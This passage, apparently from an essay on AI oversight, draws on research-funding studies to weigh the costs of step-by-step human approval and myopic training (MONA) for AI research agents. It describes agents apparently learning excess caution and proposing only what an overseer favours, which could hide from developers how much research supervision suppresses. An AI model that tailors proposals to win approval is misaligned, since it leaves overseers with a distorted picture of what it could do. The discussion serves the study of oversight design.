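Funding in stages also has drawbacks. Nanda and Rhodes-Kropf (2015), in *Financing Entrepreneurial Experimentation*, argue that investors can hardly learn what a new technology is worth without investing in stages, but that doing so can also change which technologies get developed. One reason is that a good project may run out of money between stages. Nanda and Rhodes-Kropf (2016), in *Financing Risk and Innovation*, show that investors who expect later funding to be scarce will choose less innovative companies from the start. Step-by-step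 approval could have a similar effect, because an overseer who expects someone else to refuse the second half of an experiment has good reason to refuse the first half.

Hughes avoids part of the conflict between stopping projects quickly and tolerating failure by funding the scientist instead of the project. An investigator can drop a failing line of work within weeks and keep the laboratory. This works as long as the scientist is willing to admit that the project has failed.

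### From scientists to trained agents

Scientists avoid risk partly because they could lose their laboratory, their staff and their career. An AI agent has no career to lose, but it could still learn to avoid risk, depending on how its developers calculate its reward. If they train it on outcomes, stop projects that start badly and give each stopped project zero reward, the agent is in much the same position as the lemonade seller who faced dismissal. It may then learn to prefer projects with quick, modest results. The developers could instead judge a series of projects by its best few results, much as Hughes asks for only five papers.

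Under MONA, developers don't have to choose between encouraging bold proposals and abandoning the ones that fail, because the overseer can stop a project after any step without reducing the reward for having started it. In this respect, the studies of scientists make step-by-step approval look more harmful than it would be for a myopically trained agent.

An agent might also be less cautious than a person. In the lemonade game, sharing in all profits did the most damage among players who disliked risk. But even the less cautious half found the school less often under that contract than under the late-profit one, so removing risk aversion would not solve the whole problem. An overseer who dislikes risk could also make the agent cautious by giving low approval to anything that will probably fail.

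In other ways, the human evidence may understate the loss. Reviews every three to five years leave scientists free to follow a hunch, run an unplanned experiment or, like Capecchi, ignore the reviewers. An agent that needs approval for every experiment has none of this freedom. The funding studies compare review intervals of several years, so extrapolating from them to hourly reviews would be rash.

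Much of the loss may also happen before review, when scientists decide what to propose. Azoulay and Greenblatt cite a survey of scientists supported by Fast Grants, a program that gave out research money quickly. Of those surveyed, 78% said they would change their research significantly if funding agencies did not constrain them. The proposals they would otherwise have written don't appear in rejection statistics. Training on approval could have the same effect, because an agent that has learned what its overseer likes will rarely propose anything else. A developer who found that the overseer approved 95% of an agent's proposals might wrongly conclude that supervision was preventing very little research.

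The biggest difference may be the price of an attempt. The average NIH research project grant exceeded $580,000 in 2021, while Jaffe and Sherburn's AI research attempts with Claude Opus 5.5 cost an average of $282. A laboratory could make about 2,000 such attempts for the price of one grant, so an overseer can approve many ideas that will probably fail and let each one run long enough to find out. This applies to research that an agent can do on a computer. If the agent needs mice, a clinical trial or a year of measurements, its failures will cost about as much as a scientist's, and its overseer will have the same reasons as a grant committee to be cautious.
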